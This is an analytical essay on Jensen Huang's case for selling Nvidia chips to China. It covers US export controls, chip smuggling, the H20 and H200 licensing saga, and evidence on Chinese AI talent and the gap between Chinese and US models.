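# Jensen Huang and Nvidia on Chinese AI: Homegrown Talent, Export Controls and Chip Smuggling

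## Huang's argument and the case against it

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips developers use to train and run AI models. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, co-founded it in 1993. Most of the world's AI models depend on Nvidia hardware, so US policy on China's AI industry has largely concerned what Nvidia may sell there.

The main instrument is export controls, which ban the sale of certain advanced chips to China or require a government licence for it. The Biden administration introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Each time, Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied, including the H20 after the second round. In January 2025 the same administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which, as PC Gamer explained, would have split countries into three groups with different access to American chips. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20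 in April 2025, and on 12 May it scrapped the diffusion rule, days before it was due to take effect. It later allowed H20 sales again, and around the start of 2026 it approved the H200, a more powerful chip though not Nvidia's best, on conditions that included an adequate supply for American buyers. Late in 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China despite having permission, as ABC News reported in *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

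### Huang's argument

Huang has argued for years that Nvidia should be able to sell advanced chips in China, and his argument starts with the number and quality of Chinese AI researchers. On 19 May 2025, at the Computex trade fair in Taiwan, he told Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, that "50% of the world's AI researchers are Chinese" and "you're not going to stop them from advancing AI" (*An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls*, 2025). He had used the same figure in April at the Hill and Valley Forum, a Washington conference of technology executives and politicians. Huang also called the work of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, "deeply excellent", and said that anyone who walked the aisles at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would find plenty of researchers from China.

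That last remark is hard to reconcile with a change Huang later made to the figure. In May 2025 he said that half of the world's AI researchers *were Chinese*. By October 2025, in an interview covered by Fortune (2025), he was saying that about half were *in China*. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the Chinese "have 50% of the world's AI researchers", and also that most of the researchers in "all of these AI labs" are Chinese. The distinction matters because a researcher who grew up in Wuhan and works in San Francisco counts as Chinese but not as being in China, and contributes to American progress. Huang sometimes says that half of the world's developers, a much larger group, are in China too, for instance in The Nightly's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears*.

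Huang's description of how close China is has varied even more. "China is right behind us", he said in spring 2025, and in the same weeks, according to The Nightly's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is 'right behind' in AI*, he credited the Chinese technology company Huawei with "enormous progress in the last several years". Later in 2025, on the BG2 podcast, he put the gap in chip technology at "nanoseconds", as CRN Asia's *Can US tech firms afford to sit out China?* recounted. He made his boldest claim in November 2025, when he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. Nvidia quickly put out a softer statement from Huang, saying that China was nanoseconds behind America in AI and that it was vital that America win. Five months later he told Patel that the United States "is ahead", with a hundred times more compute (processing power for training and running AI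 models) than anywhere else. I doubt these statements fit a single estimate of the gap, but Huang draws the same lesson from each of them, that America should run faster and sell more widely, and should not try to hold China back.

Huang argued to Patel that Chinese researchers could keep up without American chips. Chinese factories make chips on a 7-nanometre process, several generations behind the processes that Nvidia's suppliers use. Huang said developers could make up the difference by linking four or ten times as many of these weaker chips, because AI is a parallel computing problem, meaning that the work can be divided among many chips at once. This takes more electricity, but China has plenty of it; Huang spoke of data centres there that stand fully powered and empty. Nvidia's main selling point is the amount of computing its chips do per watt, and a buyer with spare electricity has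 less reason to pay for that. Huang also said that 7-nanometre chips were roughly level with Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H20 and H200, and that labs had trained most of today's models on Hopper.

Huang says hardware now improves by about 25% a year, while better computer science can improve performance tenfold. His examples include the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of a model processes any given piece of text, and newer attention mechanisms, which reduce the computing a model needs to relate the parts of a text to one another. If most advances come from algorithms, which customs checks cannot stop, then the "army of AI researchers" is China's "fundamental advantage".

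Compute still matters, and Huang does not say otherwise. He argues that China already has enough of it to build something dangerous, so a ban on sales comes too late to prevent that. Patel had asked him about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was then withholding from the public because it was so good at finding security holes in software. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained it on "fairly mundane capacity", of a kind and quantity "abundantly available in China".

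Huang argues that a ban does change who gets the business. He told journalists at Computex in May 2025 that "export control was a failure", according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). Chinese researchers "will use the second-best", he said in Financial Times remarks cited in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang criticizes US curbs on AI chip sales* (2025), and that comes from local companies. He mostly means Huawei, which is on a US trade blacklist. In 2025 he called Huawei "quite formidable" and said its newest AI chip rivalled the H200, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang applauds US trade moves*. By 2026 he was describing Huawei as "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. American firms lose a market that Huang values at $50 billion a year. The American Bazaar quoted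 him as saying that Nvidia's share of it went from 95% to zero.

Huang worries more about Nvidia's platform than about lost revenue. Developers write software for the chips they have. As more of them write for Nvidia's chips, the applications improve, which sells more chips and attracts more developers. CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, owes its position to this loop. If Nvidia is shut out of China, Huang argues, half of the world's developers (by his count) will start the same loop on Huawei hardware. Chinese labs release many of their models openly, for anyone to download and run. If those models run best on Huawei chips, buyers in the Middle East and the global south will want Huawei chips. "The day that DeepSeek comes out on Huawei first", Huang told Patel, would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". He would rather have Chinese developers depend on American technology than have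 the rest of the world depend on Chinese technology.

Huang describes AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, followed by chips, infrastructure, AI models and applications. He told Thompson that the diffusion rule would "protect one layer at the expense of everything else". The protected layer is AI models, where Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money.

Patel questioned whether Chinese labs would remain dependent on Nvidia. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China, he said, but Chinese makers still came to dominate the car and phone markets there. He added that American labs already move their models between Nvidia's chips and rival chips designed by Google and Amazon. "We are not a car", Huang answered. He said drivers can change brands overnight, but computing platforms are harder to leave, and cited x86 and ARM, two families of processor design that programmers have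 kept using for decades. Moving a model off Nvidia takes a lot of work, he argued, which most people would rather avoid.

These two halves of Huang's case are in some tension. His claim that bans are futile requires Huawei's chips to be good enough to replace Nvidia's, while his claim that sales create dependence requires Nvidia's chips to be hard to replace. Both can be true if switching is difficult but a ban leaves Chinese labs no alternative. In that case, though, the ban does hinder those labs, at least until they finish switching, and hindering them is the purpose of the controls.

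### The reply to Anthropic

The talent claim was part of a dispute in spring 2025. On 30 April, Anthropic, the American lab that makes the Claude models, published a post supporting the diffusion rule. It asked for tighter export thresholds for the middle group of countries and more money for enforcement. It also described Chinese smuggling of AI chips. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* quotes its reference to "documented cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars worth of chips". In two of Anthropic's examples, smugglers had hidden chips in false pregnancy bellies and packed them with live lobsters.

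Nvidia replied within a day or so. A spokesperson said American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" travelling in baby bumps, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*. The spokesperson added that China had half of the world's AI researchers, with capable experts "at every layer of the AI stack". TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* gave the full closing remark, that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

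Together, the two points only weakly support the idea that China has progressed without smuggled chips. Excellent researchers want chips as much as mediocre ones do, and probably more, so a country could have half of the world's talent and a busy smuggling trade. The spokesperson mocked the oddest smuggling anecdotes but, in the remarks that reporters quoted, did not address the hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips allegedly smuggled. Anthropic answered that shell companies and smuggling were a "well-documented issue", and that national security mattered more than any one company's interest.

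### What Huang still held in December 2026

Nineteen months later, Huang was answering questions under oath about smuggling. Two House committees and the Senate Banking Committee asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and about his affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that US intelligence officials suspect her of connections to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he had given her no confidential information and had not believed she was a spy. He had already announced his resignation because of the affair, but Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later at President Trump's urging.

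Huang still made the case for selling to China, but in a narrower form. In prepared remarks to the House committees on 1 December, he wrote that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry and give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and set standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", he said, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), referring to the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. But he also said that national security required some boundaries on sales, and that American companies should compete and win "within those boundaries".

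Two days later, in his opening statement to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang set out three principles: the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, and open models are important to America's freedom to innovate. The first principle contains the dependence argument. Huang left out the talent claim about half of the world's researchers, did not say that China was close behind, and did not call export controls a failure. He described export compliance as "essential to protecting national security". Nvidia had once laughed off smuggling, but Huang now wrote that "no company alone" could stop it, and under questioning he agreed that it was happening.

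I think this was more a softening of emphasis than a change of mind. Huang had told Patel in April that America "should always be first", and Thompson a year before that America should win. Still, someone who read only the December statements would not guess that he had recently called the whole policy a failure.

### The case for keeping chips from China

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes nearly the opposite view. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," he wrote in a policy statement of 27 July 2026. The reasoning has been stable since Anthropic's 2025 post, which called America's compute advantage "essential for national security and economic prosperity", a line quoted in Maginative's *NVIDIA and Anthropic Clash Over AI Chip Export Controls*. Both countries have gifted researchers, but America has far more compute, and an American company designs the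 chips that China would need to close the gap.

Patel, who said he was playing devil's advocate and had not made up his mind, put this case to Huang. Export controls also keep China from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print the finest circuits. Without them, Chinese factories are stuck at 7 nanometres. By some estimates, China can produce only about a tenth as much computing power as America. American labs therefore reach each dangerous capability first, which gives them time to prepare. Patel's example was Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Because Anthropic got there first, it could hold the model back while American companies patched their software. Patel argued that a Chinese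 lab would have no reason to do the same. He added that a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand, and running more copies takes more chips.

Patel's cleverest argument starts from Huang's own premises, that China has superb researchers and electricity to spare. Patel argued that researchers need compute to be productive, and noted that DeepSeek's founder had named compute as the bottleneck. If China has spare electricity, then what it lacks is chips, and it can power every chip America sells it. On this account, China's talent and energy are reasons to withhold chips. Much of the dispute depends on whether researchers are a substitute for compute, as Huang treats them, or a complement to it, as Patel does.

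Huang also accused Patel of arguing from extremes, as if any compute in Chinese hands meant that America would "lose everything". Patel said there was no magic threshold, and that more compute lets a lab train a better model and run more copies of it. Huang asked him to admit in return that every extra sale benefits the American technology industry. When Patel asked how building on American chips would stop a Chinese lab from launching cyberattacks, Huang said, "There's no guarantee either way", and proposed talks between American and Chinese researchers on what not to use AI for. The proposal is sensible, but America could hold those talks whether or not it allows the sales.

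Patel relayed a harsher version of the argument from Amodei, who compares selling chips to China for the sake of the American technology stack to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Huang called the comparison "lunacy" and said that, by that logic, one might as well withhold microprocessors, memory chips or electricity. Patel pointed out that America does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory chips.

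Both Republicans and Democrats in Congress are alarmed about the possibility of advanced chips reaching China. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened the hearing of 3 December 2026 by describing a race to control machine intelligence that America must not lose. He listed the ways around the export controls: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access, in which Chinese developers rent time on chips in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand without importing them. If advanced chips are going to China, Scott said, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that apart from Huang and "his friends in the Trump administration", she had not met a single American of either party who wanted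 the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. She also accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify the chip sales.

House critics criticised Huang's judgement. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican summary of his 1 December interview, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang said he was not aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips and would defer to the government on military uses. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, and Brian Mast, who chairs Foreign Affairs, called this "willful blindness" in the Select Committee's press release, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), and asked Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year. Both documents are by Huang's critics,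 who chose excerpts to support their case.

Moolenaar's committee gives talent a smaller role than Huang does in explaining China's progress. In an April 2025 report on DeepSeek, the committee said that the lab relied on large numbers of Nvidia chips, and asked whether some had reached it in breach of the export controls. It also said that DeepSeek had very probably used distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation gives a lab some of the benefit of the compute a rival used to train its model. If the committee is right, part of what looks like Chinese ingenuity depends on American chips and the outputs of American models.

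The executive branch is less united. Members of the Trump administration have backed Huang's argument, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial and that America's lead "has to be sustained". In the Stratechery interview, Thompson agreed with Huang about selling chips. He thought it "precisely backwards" to restrict chips while letting China buy the machines that make them, since the machines are much easier to track.

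### Who stands to gain

Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in Huang's conclusion. The April 2025 stop on H20 sales alone led it to write off $5.5 billion, and Huang told Thompson that it had walked away from another $15 billion in sales. It now earns little in China. In the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, licensed H200 shipments to customers based there made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, partly because Chinese restrictions kept it from selling everything Washington had licensed. Its interest is mainly in the $50 billion market it might have there and in keeping developers from moving away from CUDA.

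Anthropic has an interest in export controls too, though Amodei's critics tend to emphasize it more than he does. It competes with Chinese labs, so limiting their access to compute helps it. It also trains and runs its models partly on Nvidia hardware. American labs complain that they cannot get enough compute, and Anthropic might buy some of the chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China.

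## How far Chinese researchers explain China's progress

### The gap between Chinese and American models

Chinese AI labs are some months behind American ones, but they narrowed the gap during 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one index of model capability. American labs have built every model at the top of that index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

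In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested until then, was about eight months behind the frontier. Its method comes from exam marking, with models as the students and test tasks as the questions. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared the models by ability and release date. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

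DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were two months old. The disagreement comes largely from tests that DeepSeek left out of its report. V4 came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics problems, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance. Labs can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones are probably the better guide, which makes a gap of eight months more believable than a gap of two.

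Newer Chinese models shortened the lag that summer. In June, Z.ai, a Beijing company founded by researchers from Tsinghua University, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model six months older. In July the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought it had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. However, a government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), rated its hacking skills significantly below those of the newest frontier models. A month later the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind".

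Some analysts express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). By October, the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at around 3%. Stanford's AI Index gave a figure of 2.7% for March, according to Fortune (2026). That figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, which on the usual scale for such ratings means that voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. The zero on that scale is arbitrary, so dividing 39 by the total score gives a meaningless percentage. Months of lag are easier to interpret, although they also leave out models that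 American labs have built but not released.

### Half are Chinese, or half are in China?

Huang credits China's researchers for how close the country is to the United States in AI. As evidence, he claims that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese or, in his later wording, in China.

The best-known source for figures of this kind is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. It looked at researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, perhaps the most prestigious AI conference, which in those years rejected at least three-quarters of submissions. It treated these researchers as a stand-in for roughly the top fifth of the field, and recorded where each took a first degree, went to graduate school and worked. It used the first degree as a rough guide to country of origin, so a "Chinese-origin researcher" in these studies is someone with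 a first degree from China, wherever that person works now.

The NeurIPS 2019 sample had 675 authors. Chinese-origin researchers made up 29% and Americans 20%, but only 11% of the sample worked at Chinese institutions, compared with 59% at American ones. By 2022, the Chinese-origin share had risen to 47%, with 28% of authors at Chinese institutions and 42% at American ones.

Two teams have since repeated the exercise for NeurIPS 2025. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) covered almost 4,000 researchers who wrote 600 randomly chosen papers. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* in September 2026. It covered 10,280 researchers, of whom nearly 60% had first degrees from China and 13% from the United States, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).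 The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the shares by workplace.

| NeurIPS authors | First degree in China | Work in China | Work in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (MacroPolo) | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 (MacroPolo) | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025 (The Economist) | 51% | 37% | 32% |
| 2025 (Carnegie Endowment) | nearly 60% | 41% | 34% |

On these numbers, the claim that half of top AI researchers are Chinese is about right, and perhaps an understatement, but the claim that half are in China is too high. Around two-fifths of NeurIPS authors are based there, and when Huang was using that wording in October 2025, the latest count was 28%. The trend does favour him. More of these researchers now work in China than in America, and The Economist calculated that if the past decade's trend continues, those based in China could outnumber those based in America by two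 to one in 2028.

A broader count gives Huang more support. The data company Digital Science counts active AI researchers in Dimensions, its database of research publications (Ellis, 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*). By that measure, China has more of them than America, Britain and Europe combined. But the totals are unstable. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) put China's total at 30,000 in July 2025. Sixteen months later, 凤凰网 put it at 51,000, against 14,000 in America. China is unlikely to have trained 21,000 more researchers in that time, so some of the increase probably comes from the way the company counts. Students make up 47% of the Chinese total, compared with about 30% in the West.

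NeurIPS authors are a more select group and don't represent AI researchers worldwide. The Economist pointed out that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese labs release their models openly and may be more willing to publish. America's best researchers increasingly work at secretive companies that publish little. The sample leaves out anyone who spent 2025 improving an unreleased model at Anthropic or OpenAI and wrote no paper about it. These biases all inflate China's share. First degrees are also an imperfect guide to origin, because someone who moved from Shanghai to California at the age of ten is counted as American. The two 2025 studies looked at the same conference, but their figures for Chinese origin differ by several percentage points, so the results must depend a good deal on how each team chose and traced its authors.

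The 2022 Tracker also looked at roughly the top 2% of researchers and found that America was still "far and away the leading destination" for them. If a handful of exceptional people account for most breakthroughs, this group matters more than the top 20%.

### Chinese talent in America

Even an accurate count of Chinese-origin researchers would not explain much about China's progress, because so many of them work in the United States. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) returned to the 2019 sample of 675 people, which included 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. Six years later, after visa scares, a pandemic and espionage prosecutions, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions. Ten had left for Chinese companies or universities and three for other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for American companies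 and 40 were professors.

America's dependence on researchers educated in China has grown. In The Economist's sample, about 35% of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, as many as had an American one. Of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, 15% had at least one Chinese degree.

More Chinese-origin researchers are now staying in China. By The Economist's count, 68% of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees were working in China in 2025, up from about a third in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang worry more about this than about researchers leaving America. Their 87% figure covers only researchers who had already settled in America by 2019, so it doesn't capture students in Beijing who now decide not to apply there.

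Returning researchers are few, but some have been very important. One of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's group is Yang Zhilin, who took his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. He returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the lab that later made Kimi K3. Moonshot's success is hard to credit entirely to either China or the United States.

Judging by the table above, the number of researchers in a country does not alone determine how good its models are. By 2025 more NeurIPS authors worked in China than in America, but the best Chinese models were still about eight months behind in spring 2026. One explanation is that China's researchers are younger, and researchers take years to become productive. Another is that America's advantage comes from something else, most obviously compute. Sheehan and Zhuang, who also put great weight on talent, say America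 has "a major edge" in access to the most advanced chips.

### The people behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek can be studied more closely because it names the people who write its papers. In April 2025, Zegart and Johnston (2025) published *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, which traced the careers of people credited on the lab's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications that lists each author's institutional affiliations over time. In June 2026, they extended the work to seven papers and 356 authors in a study for the Hoover Institution (2026).

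They found affiliations for 271 of the 356 authors. Of those, 145, or 53.5%, had only been affiliated with Chinese institutions. This is the study's main figure, and it leaves out the other 85 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers would be 41% if all 85 had spent time abroad and 65% if none had. Either way, a large part of the team that built some of China's best models trained entirely in China, so America could not have stopped them by refusing them visas.

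This is easy to overstate, however. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* described DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China" and China's frontier AI as the work of "talent that never left". The Hoover study found that 80 authors had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. They were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them are now in China. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, the study found only ten with purely Chinese careers. The Economist reported that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. Both findings can be true, since many of these stays abroad were short. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 authors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States, long enough for a research visit but not for a doctorate.

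The citation figures may be misleading. A few heavily cited researchers could account for the average of 4,108, and in 2025 the equivalent group averaged 2,168 citations with a median of only 565. Mistaken identity may be a bigger problem. Many Chinese researchers have the same name when it is written in Latin letters, and a catalogue can easily merge two of them into one. The 2025 study lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the current employers of DeepSeek authors, which is surprising and may be an error. A merged profile has more affiliations and citations than either real person. Such errors would therefore create nonexistent, highly cited authors with American ties and make the homegrown share look smaller than it is.

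DeepSeek credited 197 people on the paper for its V3 model, but about a quarter of them were not researchers and instead labelled data or worked in business and compliance.

### What skilled researchers do not rule out

Zegart and Johnston conclude that DeepSeek's talent is a challenge to America "that export controls and computing investments alone cannot address". That seems fair, but their evidence is about who the researchers are and cannot show what resources they had. A brilliant team can still train its models on foreign chips, learn from a competitor's outputs and read stolen documents. DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 for $6 million covered only the final training run. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true cost of compute closer to half a billion dollars, which means DeepSeek's researchers had a lot of chips.

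American labs and officials have focused on distillation, in which a lab trains its model on answers from a competitor's model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude "to illicitly extract Claude's capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has separately accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology.

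These are accusations by a competitor and by a government in a trade dispute with China. Anthropic can see its own account records, so it is well placed to know about the traffic, though less well placed to know how much the traffic helped. Even at a thousand words each, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion words, and large models learn from trillions. But labs use examples like these late in training, to teach a model how to reason through a problem or use software tools, and at that stage a fairly small number of good examples can make a big difference.

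The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's weak results on hacking tests fit Anthropic's accusation. This is plausible, because Anthropic's public models refuse many hacking requests, and a model trained on their outputs can't learn from answers they never give. But a lab that cared less about hacking would get the same results. GLM-5.2, from a lab that Anthropic did not name in its accusation, was if anything stronger at hacking than at other tasks. CAISI found that it matched a four-month-old American model at hacking and a six-month-old one overall.

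Cost is better evidence of real skill. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs, and 53% cheaper on one of them. Distillation can teach a model what to answer, but developers can't learn from those answers how to design a model that produces them with less computing. DeepSeek's researchers had to work that out themselves or learn it from published research. However, the comparison is based on the prices companies charge, which a company can choose to set low.

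Chinese labs have been some months behind American ones, but this lag does not show how much of their progress comes from their own researchers. A lab that relied on distillation would stay behind the model it was copying, usually by some months, but good researchers with fewer chips would also be some months behind. A Chinese model that was clearly ahead of every American one would be much harder to attribute to copying.

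Distillation is different from espionage, although politicians often call both theft. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported American accusations of "intellectual property theft", which could mean either. A lab that distils uses answers that another company sells to its customers, usually in breach of the terms of service, while a spy takes things the company does not sell, such as its source code, its chip designs or the model itself. The difference matters for Huang's argument because a lab that distils still needs capable researchers and plenty of compute to build and train its own model, whereas it could run a stolen model at once with much less of either.

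Suspicion of espionage also affects where researchers work. Sheehan and Zhuang write that America brought a series of high-profile cases against Chinese researchers in various fields, and that many collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. If such cases persuade talented people to stay in China or return there, they add to the advantage that Huang says China has.

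## Whether export controls failed, and Nvidia's campaign to sell the H20

While Huang was praising China's researchers in spring 2025, Nvidia was trying to win back the right to sell them chips.

### From the H20 to the H200

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. The H20 is slow by Nvidia's standards but has plenty of fast memory, which makes it well suited to running already trained models. Some critics thought Chinese companies were using it for training too. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* argued that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had put H20s in a facility that trained a large model, and that this very likely breached US limits on using such chips in supercomputers.

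Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia warned investors of a $5.5 billion charge and that its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, according to Nvidia's May results (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule took effect, about 12% of its data-centre revenue. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

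A week before those results, Huang said at Computex that export controls were a failure. As evidence, he said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% at the start of Joe Biden's presidency to 50%, and that the controls had given Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development" (SpaceDaily, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, 2025).

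Huang did much of the campaigning himself. In July 2025 he met Trump in Washington and then flew to Beijing to meet Chinese officials. During that trip Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of H20 licences, three months after stopping the sales. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, called the reversal quiet. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that America wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to its technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy, according to Fortune (2025).

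By then Beijing had turned against the H20. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. The H20 did not sell, even though Huang had won over the US government.

The H200 followed a similar course. Huang lobbied for months, and Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in October 2025. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule in January let officials judge each licence application on its merits. To collect the money, the government had Nvidia bring the chips from Taiwan into the United States and pay a 25% tariff before sending them on to China, according to Technopolis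 News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The government probably taxed the chips as imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. On 14 July 2026, however, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing cleared the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company still had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about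 10,000 H200s each. Roughly 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them in, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

On 17 November Kress, then standing in for Huang as chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ended 25 October. An H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so that sum would pay for roughly 100,000. Most of the chips in Hong Kong must therefore be missing from that quarter's reported sales, and it is unclear who owns them.

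Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Washington had issued new licensing rules the day before, and Huang had resigned the previous week. But Beijing's limits would have been reason enough, since chips were already waiting at the border. Huang returned later that month, but no new shipments had been reported by early December. On 28 November The Star's *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026) found no sign that the curbs were easing.

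### What market share can show

Huang's main evidence that the controls failed is Nvidia's lost market share. Nvidia did lose share, but that doesn't show whether the controls slowed Chinese AI.

Suppose Chinese companies would buy 100 units of compute a year, 95 from Nvidia and 5 from Huawei. If America bans Nvidia's sales and Huawei doubles its output to 10, China gets a tenth of the compute it would have had. If Huawei raises its output to 100 instead, China gets as much compute as it would have had without the ban. Nvidia's share falls from 95% to zero in both cases, so Huang's percentages don't show how much the ban reduced China's compute.

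Huang measured the fall in Nvidia's market share to 50% from the start of Biden's presidency in January 2021, almost two years before the first controls on AI chips. According to Nvidia's annual reports, its revenue from China, including Hong Kong and products other than AI chips, rose from about $7 billion in the year to January 2022 to about $17 billion in the year to January 2025. Nvidia was selling more in China, mostly chips it had weakened to comply with the rules, while local companies took a larger share of a fast-growing market.

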